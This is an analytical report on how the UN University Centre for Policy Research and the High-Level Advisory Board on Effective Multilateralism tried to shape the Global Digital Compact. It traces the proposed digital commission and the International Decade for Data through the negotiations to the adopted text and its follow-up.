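# UNU-CPR and the Global Digital Compact: its work for Our Common Agenda and the Summit of the Future

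## UNU-CPR's role between Our Common Agenda and the Summit of the Future

The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) is a think tank inside the UN system that advises the UN and its member states on policy. In September 2021, Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation, in which he proposed a Summit of the Future. The Summit took place in New York in September 2024 and adopted the Pact for the Future. One annex to the Pact is the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and artificial intelligence (AI).

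Between Our Common Agenda and the Summit of the Future, UNU-CPR was secretariat to the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism (the Advisory Board), 12 people whom Guterres asked for ideas ahead of the Summit. It then spent more than a year promoting the Advisory Board's recommendations, which included a global commission on digitalization, an international framework for data and a global architecture for AI. UNU-CPR has since written that its research helped to shape the outcome. Assessing that claim requires knowing who proposed what, when, and to whom.

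### The university and its centre

The centre's parent, the United Nations University (UNU), is more a research network than an ordinary university. The General Assembly decided to found it in December 1972, and it began work in Tokyo in September 1975. At the end of 2022 it had institutes in 12 countries, 746 personnel and 251 postgraduate students, according to the annual report of its governing Council (United Nations University, 2023). Its charter grants it academic freedom and "autonomy within the framework of the United Nations". That autonomy is limited because the Secretary-General and the head of UNESCO jointly appoint 12 of the Council's 16 members, and the Secretary-General holds another seat himself. The Secretary-General therefore helped govern UNU while UNU-CPR was supporting his agenda.

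UNU gets no money from the UN's regular budget. It is funded by host countries, income from an endowment, and money that governments, foundations and agencies give for particular projects. It expected to raise $45 million of its $127 million budget for 2022 and 2023 through projects. UNU-CPR is funded in a similar way. Switzerland helped pay for the Geneva office that UNU-CPR opened in June 2022, and the funder P4NE's grant page, *United Nations University Centre for Policy Research*, records $200,000 for work on long-term governance from 2025 to 2027.

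United Nations University set up UNU-CPR in Tokyo in 2014 and merged it with the university's New York office in 2018. David Passarelli has directed the centre since 2020. He also led the Advisory Board's secretariat in 2022 and 2023, according to *David Passarelli*, a profile by the Academic Council on the United Nations System (ACUNS).

Member states negotiate and adopt UN texts. The UN Secretariat, the organization's civil service under the Secretary-General, supports them and carries out their decisions. UNU-CPR cannot table an amendment or block a consensus, and it does not run the UN's programmes, but it is closer to the process than an outside institute would be. Its *Strategic Priorities 2022-2026* (2024) describes the centre as "formally a part of the UN system", with a place in several inter-agency processes that it uses to learn what research the UN wants. The document also calls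 the centre partly demand-driven, meaning that it takes up needs that UN leaders and member states identify.

### Our Common Agenda and the Advisory Board

In 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states pledged to strengthen global governance and asked the Secretary-General how to do it. Guterres responded with *Our Common Agenda*, in which he proposed the Summit of the Future. He also said he would ask a board led by former heads of state and government to identify where governance most needed improvement and offer options.

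The same report proposed the Compact, which was to set out "shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". Guterres suggested that it might cover, among other subjects, connecting people who are still offline, keeping the internet from fragmenting, giving people choices about how their data is used, human rights online and the regulation of AI. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a page that tracks the negotiations, traces the idea to a 2019 report by an earlier UN panel on digital cooperation and to the Secretary-General's 2020 road map for digital cooperation. The Compact was therefore proposed before the Advisory Board existed, and neither the Board nor its secretariat can take credit for the idea. An event notice, United Nations University's *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), describes UNU-CPR as supporting the *Our Common Agenda* process "from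 the outset", but gives no details of its work before the Board was created.

Guterres set up the Board in March 2022, with Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, the former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, the former prime minister of Sweden, as its chairs. The other ten members included a serving senior minister from Singapore, the head of a Chinese foreign-policy institute, an Indian economist, a Nepali climate activist and Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer on technology and politics. According to the United Nations press release *Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism*, the Board was to make "non-binding recommendations" to inform member states' deliberations at the Summit, and UNU-CPR was to support it "in close coordination with" the Executive Office of the Secretary-General, his immediate staff.

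Accounts of UNU-CPR's support for the Board differ. The fullest is UNU-CPR's project page *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023), which lists research on multilateralism and on the governance of global goods, administrative and logistical help, and "drafting the independent advisory report". The university's Council, writing shortly before publication, described the work as "helping to draft" the report. UNU-CPR says on its page for the follow-up project that it "helped develop" the report, and on an older page, *Our Sites*, it mentions only "input". All four descriptions come from the university or the centre. They are broadly consistent if the staff wrote much of the text and the Board decided what to endorse, which is how secretariats commonly work, but this makes it hard to tell whose idea any given recommendation was.

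The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism published *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), the Breakthrough report for short, on 18 April 2023, according to the Global Taskforce's notice for cities and regions, *The UN High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism recommends a special status* (2023). The report has six "shifts", which range from trust in institutions and the environment to finance and collective security. The fourth covers digital and data governance, and the sixth includes AI among emerging risks. The recommendations are the Board's own, but the co-chairs wrote in the preface that many had developed in the networks they consulted and "reflect years of effort". UNU-CPR also brought in more than 500 experts to support the work, by the university's count. A proposal in the report may therefore have originated with the centre's staff, a Board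 member or someone outside both.

### From consultations to the adopted text

Two strands of work ran in parallel after 2021, and the order of events matters to any claim that one influenced the other. Most of the dates in the middle column come from the UN's chronology, its *Global Digital Compact*, and Digital Watch.

| Date | The Compact | The Advisory Board and UNU-CPR |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Guterres proposes it in *Our Common Agenda* | |
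| March 2022 | | Guterres sets up the Board |
| October 2022 | Rwanda and Sweden become co-facilitators | |
| January–June 2023 | Consultations, with eight thematic meetings from March | Breakthrough report (18 April) |
| May 2023 | The Secretary-General's Policy Brief 5 | |
| September 2023 | Co-facilitators' issues paper | |
| October 2023 | Zambia takes over from Rwanda | UNU-CPR's brief on AI governance (17 October) |
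| February 2024 | "Possible structural elements" | |
| 1 April 2024 | Zero draft | |
| 15 May 2024 | First revision | |
| July 2024 | Third revision fails | |
| 28–29 August 2024 | Fourth revision appears, and states object | |
| 22 September 2024 | Adoption | |

Co-facilitators are ambassadors whom the president of the General Assembly appoints to run a negotiation and prepare its drafts. For the Compact, they could build on the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), known as Policy Brief 5, which set out the Secretary-General's proposal, with objectives and suggested actions under eight headings. They could also draw on submissions that his technology envoy's office had accepted from anyone until 30 April 2023.

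The co-facilitators' covering letters give some idea of whose views went into the drafts. In the letter for the zero draft (United Nations, 2024), they recalled the consultations with states and other stakeholders on the structural elements and thanked those who had sent written inputs by 8 March. In the letter for the first revision (United Nations, 2024), they said the text drew on the oral and written inputs of "Member States and observers". From then on, an outside institute's best chance of influencing the text was to have a delegation take up its point.

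The room for changes narrowed further in the summer. The co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline, and only the contested passages reopen. States objected to 35 paragraphs, according to International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organization that works on democracy. The DNS Research Federation, a research group on internet policy, complained that outsiders who had invested heavily in the process could not see which passages were in dispute. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet governance, reported in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) that the fourth revision differed only slightly from the third. He wrote that Russia and several developing countries, including India and Iran, objected within a day, mainly to its references to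 human rights and its condemnation of internet shutdowns.

When the Summit opened, Russia proposed another change to the Pact, an amendment that the Assembly set aside by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). Member states then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. One UNU-CPR page wrongly dates the adoption to 23 September. The UN's library record for the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) gives the date as 22 September, the first of the Summit's two days.

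### How a body without a vote can reach such a text

In its report for 2022, the United Nations University describes three ways it tries to influence policy. The most common is indirect, with its institutes publishing evidence and ideas that they hope will shape debate. It also works directly with UN offices, and argues that its "blue" identity as part of the UN family earns it trust that outside researchers may not get. Finally, it produces work requested by UN bodies that have found a gap in their knowledge.

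UNU-CPR used all of these between 2022 and 2024. The Executive Office commissioned the Breakthrough report. In 2022 the centre arranged for the Board's co-chairs to brief member states. Later it ran workshops on data governance and lent research staff to the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a separate group from the Advisory Board. It also had some contact with the people drafting the Compact. On the eve of the Summit, it organized a discussion of AI and the multilateral system with the Compact's co-facilitators, which UNU-CPR's *Summit of the Future* lists, but the text was almost finished by then.

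Sweden is a more suggestive link. The Advisory Board thanked Sweden's foreign ministry in the Breakthrough report among its financial and in-kind supporters, a former Swedish prime minister co-chaired the Board, and Sweden's ambassador co-facilitated the Compact throughout. Ideas could easily have passed between the Board and the Compact through these connections, but the overlap alone does not show that any did.

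The Secretariat provided direct support for the negotiations, the kind of work that brings staff close to the drafting. From February 2024 to January 2025, the Executive Office ran a project with a budget of $499,975 to assist the co-facilitators in the negotiations on the Pact and its annexes. The project consolidated 161 written inputs from member states and groups, according to the United Nations' *Advancing Our Common Agenda to address current and future challenges*, which lists no collaborating partner for the project.

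### The follow-up project and the claim of influence

UNU-CPR started a project called "Building Momentum for the Summit of the Future and Beyond" after the Board had reported, to develop and promote the Board's recommendations. The project page lists six aims, including holding national and regional dialogues, finding prominent champions for the report, and equipping member states, especially middle- and low-income ones, to take the lead on particular recommendations in the negotiations.

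The page lists 16 papers. Eight deal with data, and several of these argue for an International Decade for Data, a proposed ten-year UN programme. Three deal with AI, and none of the titles concerns the global digital commission. One of the centre's six aims was to "prioritize HLAB recommendations where uptake is most likely" (HLAB is the Advisory Board), which may explain the uneven coverage. This was a sensible use of a small staff, but it makes the centre's influence harder to judge. If the centre picked proposals that states already seemed inclined to accept, some of them would have appeared in the final text even without its help.

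After the Summit, UNU-CPR reported in a news item, *Shaping the future of global governance*, that it had promoted the Board's recommendations online and "at over 70 international events". It also stated that its research "has helped shape the Pact's priority areas". The number of events measures activity, and it is hard to check because the centre's information hub, *Contributing to the Summit of the Future*, lists ten.

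The larger claim is a self-assessment by an institute that depends on voluntary funding and has an incentive to show results. The centre supports it by pairing actions from the Pact with UNU-CPR "inputs", but some of the works it lists cannot have been inputs in the usual sense. It lists its report on reforming the international financial system as an input to several actions, yet it published that report on 20 September 2024, two days before the Pact was adopted, although the report's arguments may have circulated earlier. For two actions on young people, it lists a study that was still forthcoming. The pairings do show that the centre worked on many of the subjects the Pact covers.

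### Three checks

A better test of each digital proposal is whether the centre or the Board published it before the drafts, whether there is a documented route by which it could have reached the people who wrote them, and whether others had already proposed the same thing.

A proposal's early date is only weak evidence that it influenced the Compact, though a late date can rule that out. The date of Policy Brief 5 matters as well as that of the April 2024 zero draft, because the brief had covered much of the same material 11 months earlier. The Breakthrough report preceded the brief by only a few weeks, and both documents came out of work close to the Secretary-General's Executive Office. A phrase that appears in both may have passed from either one to the other, or may have come from a third source.

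A route is documented if there is a written record of a submission to the consultations, a delegation's statement taking up the proposal, a co-facilitator's acknowledgement, or a meeting with the drafters while the wording was still open. A panel discussion during the week of the Summit does not count as a documented route.

The question of who else made a proposal is the most likely to weaken a claim about UNU-CPR's influence. By 2023, governments, companies, campaigners and other parts of the UN were all submitting ideas on digital governance. If several of them had asked for the same thing, UNU-CPR may have strengthened the case for it, but the Compact would probably have contained something similar anyway.

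## The proposal for a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization

In the fourth of the Breakthrough report's six shifts, the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism wrote that several digital governance bodies bring governments, companies and civil society together, but "no single forum is responsible for agenda-setting and coordination". Governments were writing their own rules, and companies were often releasing new technology before national regulators had the capacity to deal with it. The Board thought the resulting patchwork would slow innovation and harm low-income countries and marginalized communities most.

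The Board also wrote that nobody regularly assesses the state of research on digital technology, so governments have no common assessment of its harms and benefits to guide their spending. Governments that negotiate about the climate can draw on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body through which scientists regularly assess climate research.

### What the Commission was to do

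The Board's answer to both problems was a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization, which "might have four core competencies":

- human rights in the digital age
- data governance
- inclusive and sustainable digitalization, including a usable internet connection for everyone
- a knowledge function

The Commission would resemble the IPCC in its knowledge function. It would publish regular reports on what researchers know about digital development, on how to define and measure digital harms worldwide, and on ways for people to take part fairly and safely.

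The Board looked to the Commission on the Status of Women, which dates from the UN's first years, as a model for the proposed commission. It credited that body with getting equality between women and men into the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and with building support for the later treaty against discrimination. The comparison suits the proposed commission's task of setting norms better than its membership. Only states sit on the Commission on the Status of Women, whereas the Board wanted companies and civil society to deliberate alongside governments. The Board complained that civil society in some existing forums worked on a rights agenda it had no authority to carry out.

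The Commission would also consolidate work by several UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's human rights office. Most contentiously, the Board proposed "building on and possibly integrating" the activities of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting that governments, companies, engineers and campaigners attend as equals. The IGF grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) of 2003 and 2005.

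Much of the Commission's design was still open. The Board asked states to use the Compact to support a task force that would write the Commission's terms of reference by the 2025 WSIS Forum, a yearly UN conference. The terms had to specify which groups would make which decisions. This was probably the hardest question, and the Board did not propose an answer.

### Digital harms and international courts

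The Board also proposed counting digital harms among threats to peace and security. It meant state-sponsored disinformation, interference with another country's digital infrastructure, cyberattacks and open-ended internet shutdowns. The UN already had groups where states discussed their conduct in cyberspace, but the Board thought discussion was no longer enough. It asked states to consider widening the mandates of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, and the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, so that both could act on these threats. It also wanted training and resources for national judges, especially in developing countries, and pointed to similar investments in environmental law.

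One of the two requests was much harder to meet than the other. Treaties set what each international court may hear, so states would have had to amend them, which a non-binding Compact could not do. Helping national judges required only money and political will. Guterres took up that request in Policy Brief 5 and credited the Board with the point about judicial capacity.

The co-facilitators mentioned no court or judges in the zero draft or the first revision, although they warned in both that manipulated information could "create risks for international peace and security". States later confined the Compact to non-military matters. They committed to refrain from internet shutdowns, one of the harms on the Board's list, but gave no court a role in enforcing this commitment.

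### The Digital Cooperation Forum

Secretary-General Guterres soon addressed the proposal for the Commission in Policy Brief 5, a United Nations paper published in May 2023. He argued that without a shared framework, digital policy would remain fragmented and different forums would keep duplicating each other's work. He noted that the Board had proposed its Commission to meet this need, and agreed with the Board that states should lead such a framework but that companies and civil society had to be involved.

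The Secretary-General suggested that the Summit task him with convening an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, and he cited the Board's recommendations again when he described the Forum's work. He did not ask states to create the Commission.

The Forum was a more modest body than the Commission, which was to set norms and an agenda. The Forum would review progress on the Compact, compare experience and point out gaps, without negotiating any outcome. The UN Secretariat would write an annual progress report in place of the Commission's scientific assessments. An advisory group of state, non-state and UN members, rotating every two years, would help prepare the agenda.

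The two plans also treated the IGF differently. Guterres described a "hub-and-spoke arrangement" in which the Forum was the hub and existing bodies kept their own subjects, so the IGF would continue to deal with internet governance. This dropped the Board's suggestion that a new body might absorb the IGF, but the suspicion remained that a forum in New York with a broader remit would draw ministers and money away from it.

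### The dispute over duplicate forums

This argument predated both proposals. After an earlier UN panel reported on digital cooperation in 2019, EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, consulted people in the field about the panel's recommendations. Respondents generally wanted to improve existing arrangements, and those who reviewed the options for a central forum favoured a stronger IGF.

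In *The Global Digital Compact*, Costerton, Wilson and Curran (2023) raised a further objection on behalf of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and two of the regional registries that hand out its addresses. They wrote that the UN technology envoy's office seemed to overlook the difference between the technical community and civil society. From their point of view, the Digital Cooperation Forum had the same weakness, since Guterres had designed it around states, the private sector and civil society.

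Fiona Alexander, a former US official, argued against the Forum on political grounds in an opinion piece for CEPA, a US think tank. She feared that a UN-run forum would give Russia and China an opening to replace the internet's shared governance with government control. She reported that the IGF community had written to the UN leadership asking it to strengthen the existing forum, and that advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 democracies, had raised concerns. By late 2023, she wrote, support for the Forum was "non-existent", and the co-facilitators had left it out of their three-page summary of the consultations.

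That was only slightly exaggerated. When states discussed the Compact's structure on 29 February 2024, only Bangladesh, which supported the Forum, and the United States, which did not, mentioned it by name, according to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024). Many more delegations wanted to build on existing institutions, avoid duplication or improve coordination. They included the EU, Britain, Switzerland and the United States, but also Russia, India and the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Alexander's contest between democracies and authoritarian governments therefore explains only part of the resistance. Small delegations, for example, may not have the staff for another annual meeting, whatever their views on the internet.

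The Board had anticipated the charge, writing that the Commission was meant to concentrate work already under way and that the Board did not want to add another institution to "an already cluttered landscape". This is a reasonable answer in principle to complaints about clutter, but the IGF was the only forum whose activities the Board suggested the Commission might take over. The Commission would therefore have been one more body unless it absorbed the IGF, which was what the IGF's defenders feared most. They objected to the number of meetings and also to who would control the discussion, and the Board's reply did not address control.

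### From the zero draft to the adopted text

Neither the Commission nor the Digital Cooperation Forum (DCF) appeared in the zero draft that the United Nations released in April 2024. On a mailing list about the coming review of WSIS, Jordan Carter of the organization that runs Australia's internet domain counted the Forum's absence as a win. Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official, thought the draft's new follow-up process would probably attract all the attention anyway, and joked that this was "DCF strikes back" (Cancio, 2024, *GDC zero draft*). Bruna (2024) agreed in the same thread that the process could limit the IGF in the longer term.

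They had reason to worry, because the zero draft provided for high-level meetings every two years, each with its own negotiated declaration, as well as an online portal and annual reports. The co-facilitators scaled back these plans over the next five months.

| Text | UN office | IGF and WSIS | High-level review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April 2024 | A new office in the Secretariat, with staff in Geneva | Encouragement to use the IGF for commitments on internet governance | Every two years from the 80th session (2025–26) |
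| First revision, May 2024 | An office built on the Technology Envoy's | An invitation to the IGF to start an annual policy track on the Compact | Once, in the 81st session |
| Third revision, July 2024 | The same, after consultations with states | The policy track becomes something for the IGF to consider during the WSIS review | Once, in the 82nd session (2027–28) |
| Adopted text, September 2024 | The same | Follow-up through the IGF and the WSIS Forum, with no policy track | Once, in the 82nd session |

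In May 2024, the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism, whose members include several national domain registries, argued that the IGF could do more than "amplify" the Compact, the co-facilitators' word in the first revision. In the second revision, of June 2024, the co-facilitators returned to periodic reviews and gave the IGF a clearer role, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024). The third revision would still have created new intergovernmental processes, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact News Update*.

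In the adopted Compact, states promised to build on the forums that came out of WSIS, "in particular the Internet Governance Forum". They asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the UN body that reviews progress on WSIS, to consider how it could contribute. They also invited companies, researchers and civil society groups to endorse the Compact and take part in the follow-up. This invitation falls well short of the body the Board proposed, in which such groups would have defined decision-making roles. The Compact's only new source of regular scientific assessments is the Scientific Panel, which covers AI and not digital harms in general.

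### The new office and the WSIS review

States asked the Secretary-General to propose an office that would absorb the Technology Envoy's office and coordinate digital work across the UN. The General Assembly approved the new office on 24 December 2024, and it opened a week later as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (2025). An under-secretary-general heads the office, whose main tasks include supporting the Compact's implementation. By 2026 it was also hosting events on children's safety and on the use of scientific evidence in AI governance.

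The office provides some of the coordination that the Board found missing. But it is part of the UN Secretariat, so companies and civil society have no seat in it, and it cannot set norms for governments. ICANNWiki's *Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* traces the office to the 2019 panel rather than the Board. The panel recommended that the Secretary-General appoint a technology envoy.

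The future of the IGF depended on the 20-year review of WSIS, known as WSIS+20. Before the review, a Canadian official told a workshop that the IGF was under threat and needed a stronger mandate, according to Digital Watch's *WS #143 From WSIS to GDC*. The UN General Assembly (2025) completed the review on 17 December 2025 and made the IGF permanent. The forum's earlier mandates had run for fixed terms. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports that the Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus, despite disagreements over substance and procedure, and set the next high-level review for 2035.

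The Assembly also tried to keep WSIS and the Compact from becoming rival systems. According to the ITU, it asked a group of UN agencies for a joint road map that "avoids duplication", to be ready for the Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2026. The Board's original complaint is still being made, however. Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Review Outcomes and the Path to Implementation* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting on the review's results in early 2026 repeatedly said the growing number of digital forums was causing confusion and wasting resources. They proposed streamlining the work around WSIS, without creating a new commission.

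### How far the proposal travelled

The Board published its proposal for the Commission before both Policy Brief 5 and the zero draft, so it could have influenced either. The connection is unusually well documented, at least as far as the brief, where Guterres named the proposal, endorsed part of its reasoning and then put forward a weaker body with some of the same functions. He may already have had a forum in mind, since the Board and his staff were working closely together, but he chose to present the two ideas as connected.

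The record of the proposal ends there. The co-facilitators dropped the Forum before they wrote the zero draft, and most of the delegations that spoke on the subject in February 2024 wanted to work through existing institutions. UNU-CPR does not seem to have campaigned hard for the Commission either, judging by the titles of its follow-up papers.

The provisions that states did adopt have other, better-documented sources. The office grew out of the envoy's post that the 2019 panel had recommended. The reliance on WSIS resembles a February 2024 suggestion by Switzerland, which asked for follow-up through the existing WSIS structures and named the Commission on Science and Technology for Development as a body that could plan it.

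## The proposals for a Global Data Compact and an International Decade for Data

The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism wanted data governance to be one of its proposed Global Commission's four subjects, but it also wanted a separate agreement on it. *Shift Four* (2023), the chapter of the Board's Breakthrough report that proposed the Commission, contains a second set of recommendations on how governments, companies and the UN should share and protect data. The Board was concerned about the patchwork of national rules. It was also concerned that data flows were growing fast while systems in different regions and sectors often could not exchange data.

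### A decade, a compact and a hub

States would first commit, in a political declaration in the Compact, to launch an International Decade for Data, following earlier UN decades on subjects such as safe drinking water. The first milestone would be to form a core group of governments, companies and civil society organizations to draft principles. The Board wanted the group to build on existing texts such as the Open Data Charter, a set of principles for publishing data, and to involve the people the data is about.

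The principles would go into a Global Data Compact, which states could adopt before the end of 2030. The Board's model was the Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration, a 2018 agreement that gathers existing obligations and standards on migration into one non-binding text. The data compact would also give people and companies more control over data about them, balance privacy against access, and improve data sharing between states and the UN. The Board thought it might eventually be a blueprint for a treaty. The migration compact was a somewhat discouraging precedent, since five states, including the United States and Hungary, voted against it even though it had no legal force.

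The most practical proposal was a data impact hub. It would coordinate a network of "data first responders", public and private organizations that promise before a crisis to supply or process certain data. They and the UN would agree on the safeguards in advance, in what the Board called a mutual commitment framework.

If a cyclone drove people out of a coastal region, for example, a mobile phone company could estimate where they had gone from the location of their phones. Relief agencies would normally have to negotiate access, privacy terms and the transfer of the data while people waited for food and water. Under the Board's plan, the company might already have agreed to release head counts by district, without names or phone numbers, to particular agencies for a month. When the cyclone struck, it would only have to send the counts. However, the plan relied on companies volunteering, and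 the Board did not say who would pay for the hub.

### What the Decade was for

UNU-CPR published three working papers in October and November 2023 that argued for an International Decade for Data. All three linked the Decade to artificial intelligence, because AI systems learn from data, but they proposed it for different purposes.

Verhulst (2023), in *Unlocking the Potential*, argued that excitement about AI was distracting governments from the data underneath it. Companies keep many useful datasets to themselves, and poorer countries often lack the means to collect their own. Verhulst, a data policy researcher at New York University, suggested five priorities for the Decade:

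- human rights
- the framework for sharing data in crises
- "data stewards", staff who arrange responsible sharing from inside an organization
- synthetic data, artificial records that reproduce the patterns in real ones, and other technologies that protect privacy
- more say for people and communities over how others reuse their data

He also listed 14 steps for the UN, starting with a task force under the Secretary-General.

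Passarelli, Siddiqui and Savishchenko (2023), in *An International Decade for Data*, focused more on the rules. They blamed inconsistent data policy on states' differing priorities, uneven skills in government and the lack of a shared goal. They thought AI made the problem more urgent because governments were issuing new rules on training data, security and sharing faster than small administrations and companies could follow. A Decade from 2025 to 2035 would give these smaller organizations a forum for discussion and enough time to work through disputes over definitions and scope.

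Porciuncula (2023), in *Why We Need an International Decade for Data*, thought uniform rules were unachievable and wanted interoperable ones, which could differ between countries as long as they worked together. She proposed developing them through cross-border "sandboxes", controlled trials in which governments test new rules and revise them. Porciuncula, who works for the Datasphere Initiative, a civil society organization, also complained that governments and companies had monopolized the debate. Much of the debate's vocabulary, such as "data trust", is hard to translate from English.

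Passarelli and colleagues gave the clearest reason for preferring a decade to a treaty. They wrote that conferences held under a treaty favour states, whereas a decade can bring in companies, researchers and campaigners. Porciuncula's doubts about uniform rules also support a decade, because a treaty would be premature if states could not agree on its contents. Verhulst did not compare the two. The main weakness of a decade is that it obliges nobody to do anything, so a government or company content with existing arrangements could ignore it.

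There is also little evidence that international decades work. Passarelli and colleagues counted 52 that the UN had run by 2023, and credited the Water for Life Decade of 2005 to 2015 with halving the proportion of people without safe drinking water by 2010. But the UN measured that halving from 1990, 15 years before the decade began. A decade may well draw attention and money to a problem, but it does not necessarily cause the progress made during it.

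### The search for a sponsor

In January 2024, about ten weeks before the zero draft of the Compact appeared, Passarelli and the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, argued for the idea in the business magazine *Fortune*. According to the extracts in UNU-CPR's *The World Needs an International Decade for Data* (2024), they wanted governments to take the lead by calling for a UN Decade starting in 2025.

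The campaign then turned to the G20. In *Advocating An International Decade For Data Under G20 Sponsorship*, a 2024 brief for the G20's think-tank group, Porciuncula, Passarelli and colleagues asked the G20 to set up a task force and launch the Decade itself. G20 backing would have brought money and political weight, but it would have been hard to reconcile with the argument about small administrations, most of which belong to countries outside the G20. The campaign also included an expert workshop on public-private partnerships, on which the data impact hub would have depended, and an event on data governance beyond the Compact.

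No state seems to have championed the Decade. UNU-CPR named no government that had supported the idea in its account of its influence after the Summit, and the co-facilitators did not mention it in the zero draft or the first revision. A delegation may have spoken in its favour, but states adopted the Compact without the Decade.

### From international governance to interoperable approaches

Objective 4 of the Compact deals with data. States softened it considerably during the negotiations, as its changing title suggests.

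| Text | What Objective 4 would advance | How states would work towards common rules |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April 2024 | "equitable international data governance" | Two UN commissions convene a process to agree on definitions and standards |
| First revision, May 2024 | "responsible and equitable international data governance" | Two co-facilitators start talks on a framework, aiming for consensus by 2030 |
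| Adopted text, September 2024 | "responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance approaches" | A working group holds a dialogue and reports on its progress |

In the zero draft, the United Nations co-facilitators proposed that states develop international as well as national frameworks for data and put into practice "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese initiative to let data cross borders freely under adequate protection. They named the European Union's data protection law and an African Union convention as models. By May, they had removed the initiative's name and both models from the text.

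The first revision of the Global Digital Compact came closest to the proposed Global Data Compact. In it, the United Nations co-facilitators wanted talks to begin within a year on a framework covering principles, common standards, compatible systems and the conditions for secure data flows. This framework closely resembled the agreement the Board had described and had the same target date, 2030. But diplomats would have run the talks, whereas the Board wanted a mixed group to do the drafting. The shared date means little, because most of the Global Digital Compact's commitments were due by 2030.

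States removed both the framework and its deadline from the text they adopted. They also changed the United Nations' role from promoting the "harmonization" of data rules to helping countries build capacity. They dropped a target of 50% more funding for development data but kept a similar target for the amount of data available. The only provision resembling the data impact hub is a commitment to develop open data systems for disaster warnings and crisis response, and it includes no advance promises from companies.

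In place of the framework, states asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to set up a working group on data governance "at all levels as relevant for development". The group's recommendations "may include" fundamental principles, ways to make data systems interoperable, ideas for sharing the benefits of data and options for secure cross-border data flows. States promised to continue discussions at the UN after the group reported, but did not commit to any agreement.

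### The working group

The group has 27 state members and 27 others, according to *Working group on data governance at all levels*, a page by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The states include the United States, China, India, Brazil and Germany. Of the other members, eight represent business, eight civil society, seven academia and four technical organizations. Microsoft, Alibaba and the Open Data Charter each have a representative. Porciuncula is a civil society member, and the United Nations University is among the observers.

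Members disagreed from the start about the group's purpose. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* recounts that they set aside draft terms of reference at the first meeting, in May 2025, and began again. The United States argued that data governance was a national matter and that the group should share information and build capacity, not formulate universal principles. It also opposed a reference to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil and others wanted to keep the Compact's language on the goals and on equity. The Gambia and civil society members asked for explicit remedies for power imbalances.

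Members also disagreed about whether the report should record opposing views where consensus failed. Many wanted it to, but the United States insisted that even a summary of dissent needed everyone's consent. In July 2025 the group agreed on a compromise that lets the chair describe unresolved disputes in a note but not present either side as the majority.

The CSTD's March draft terms (2025) required a report on fundamental principles, with detailed proposals for interoperability and benefit-sharing. CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025), which the group adopted in July, commit the group only to a report on progress to the General Assembly's 81st session. The change avoided a dispute over wording, but it also allowed the group to finish without agreeing on any principles.

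It then divided its work into four tracks, each led by one state and one non-state member. In September 2025 it discussed summaries of 23 to 31 submissions per track. After the first chair, Péter Major of Hungary, died, the CSTD's bureau nominated Brazilian ambassador Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota as interim chair.

By mid-2026 the group had a zero draft of its progress report, which members were due to discuss in June. They were still preparing the report at their September meeting, according to UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, and the CSTD scheduled another meeting for 4 and 5 November. Two years after states asked for the group, it had produced terms of reference, summaries of submissions and a draft, but no agreement on data governance. The group was not necessarily late, since the 81st session runs until September 2027.

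Meanwhile, work on data was again split among separate forums. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) listed the working group, a data organization in Beijing and a UN mechanism on cyberspace among the initiatives addressing data quality and interoperability separately. Schoemaker, UNU-CPR's head of digital and frontier technologies, wanted the UN to assess the state of the data behind AI models and digital services.

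### Who gains when data moves

Critics often object that making data easier to exchange benefits the largest companies most, because they have the computing power to exploit data from anywhere, while the people and public bodies that supplied it may get nothing in return. The working group has heard this argument. According to Digital Watch, one of its summaries, drawn from 31 submissions on interoperability, included a warning that closer links between data systems could lower protection standards and reinforce market concentration.

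The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, whose representative Claire Melamed is a vice-chair of the group, developed the point in a 2026 brief on AI. It argued that a small number of developers profit from other people's data, often without adequate consent or payment, and that uniform rules on data flows could deepen existing inequalities. It recommended agreeing on licences and how to share the benefits before data is used to train an AI system. It also wanted minimum standards for the workers who label and clean this data, many of whom have short contracts and low pay.

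The history of Objective 4 lends the criticism some support. In the first revision, the co-facilitators acknowledged "asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it", but states deleted those words. They kept a general principle about tackling concentrations of market power, with no measure attached to it in the data objective.

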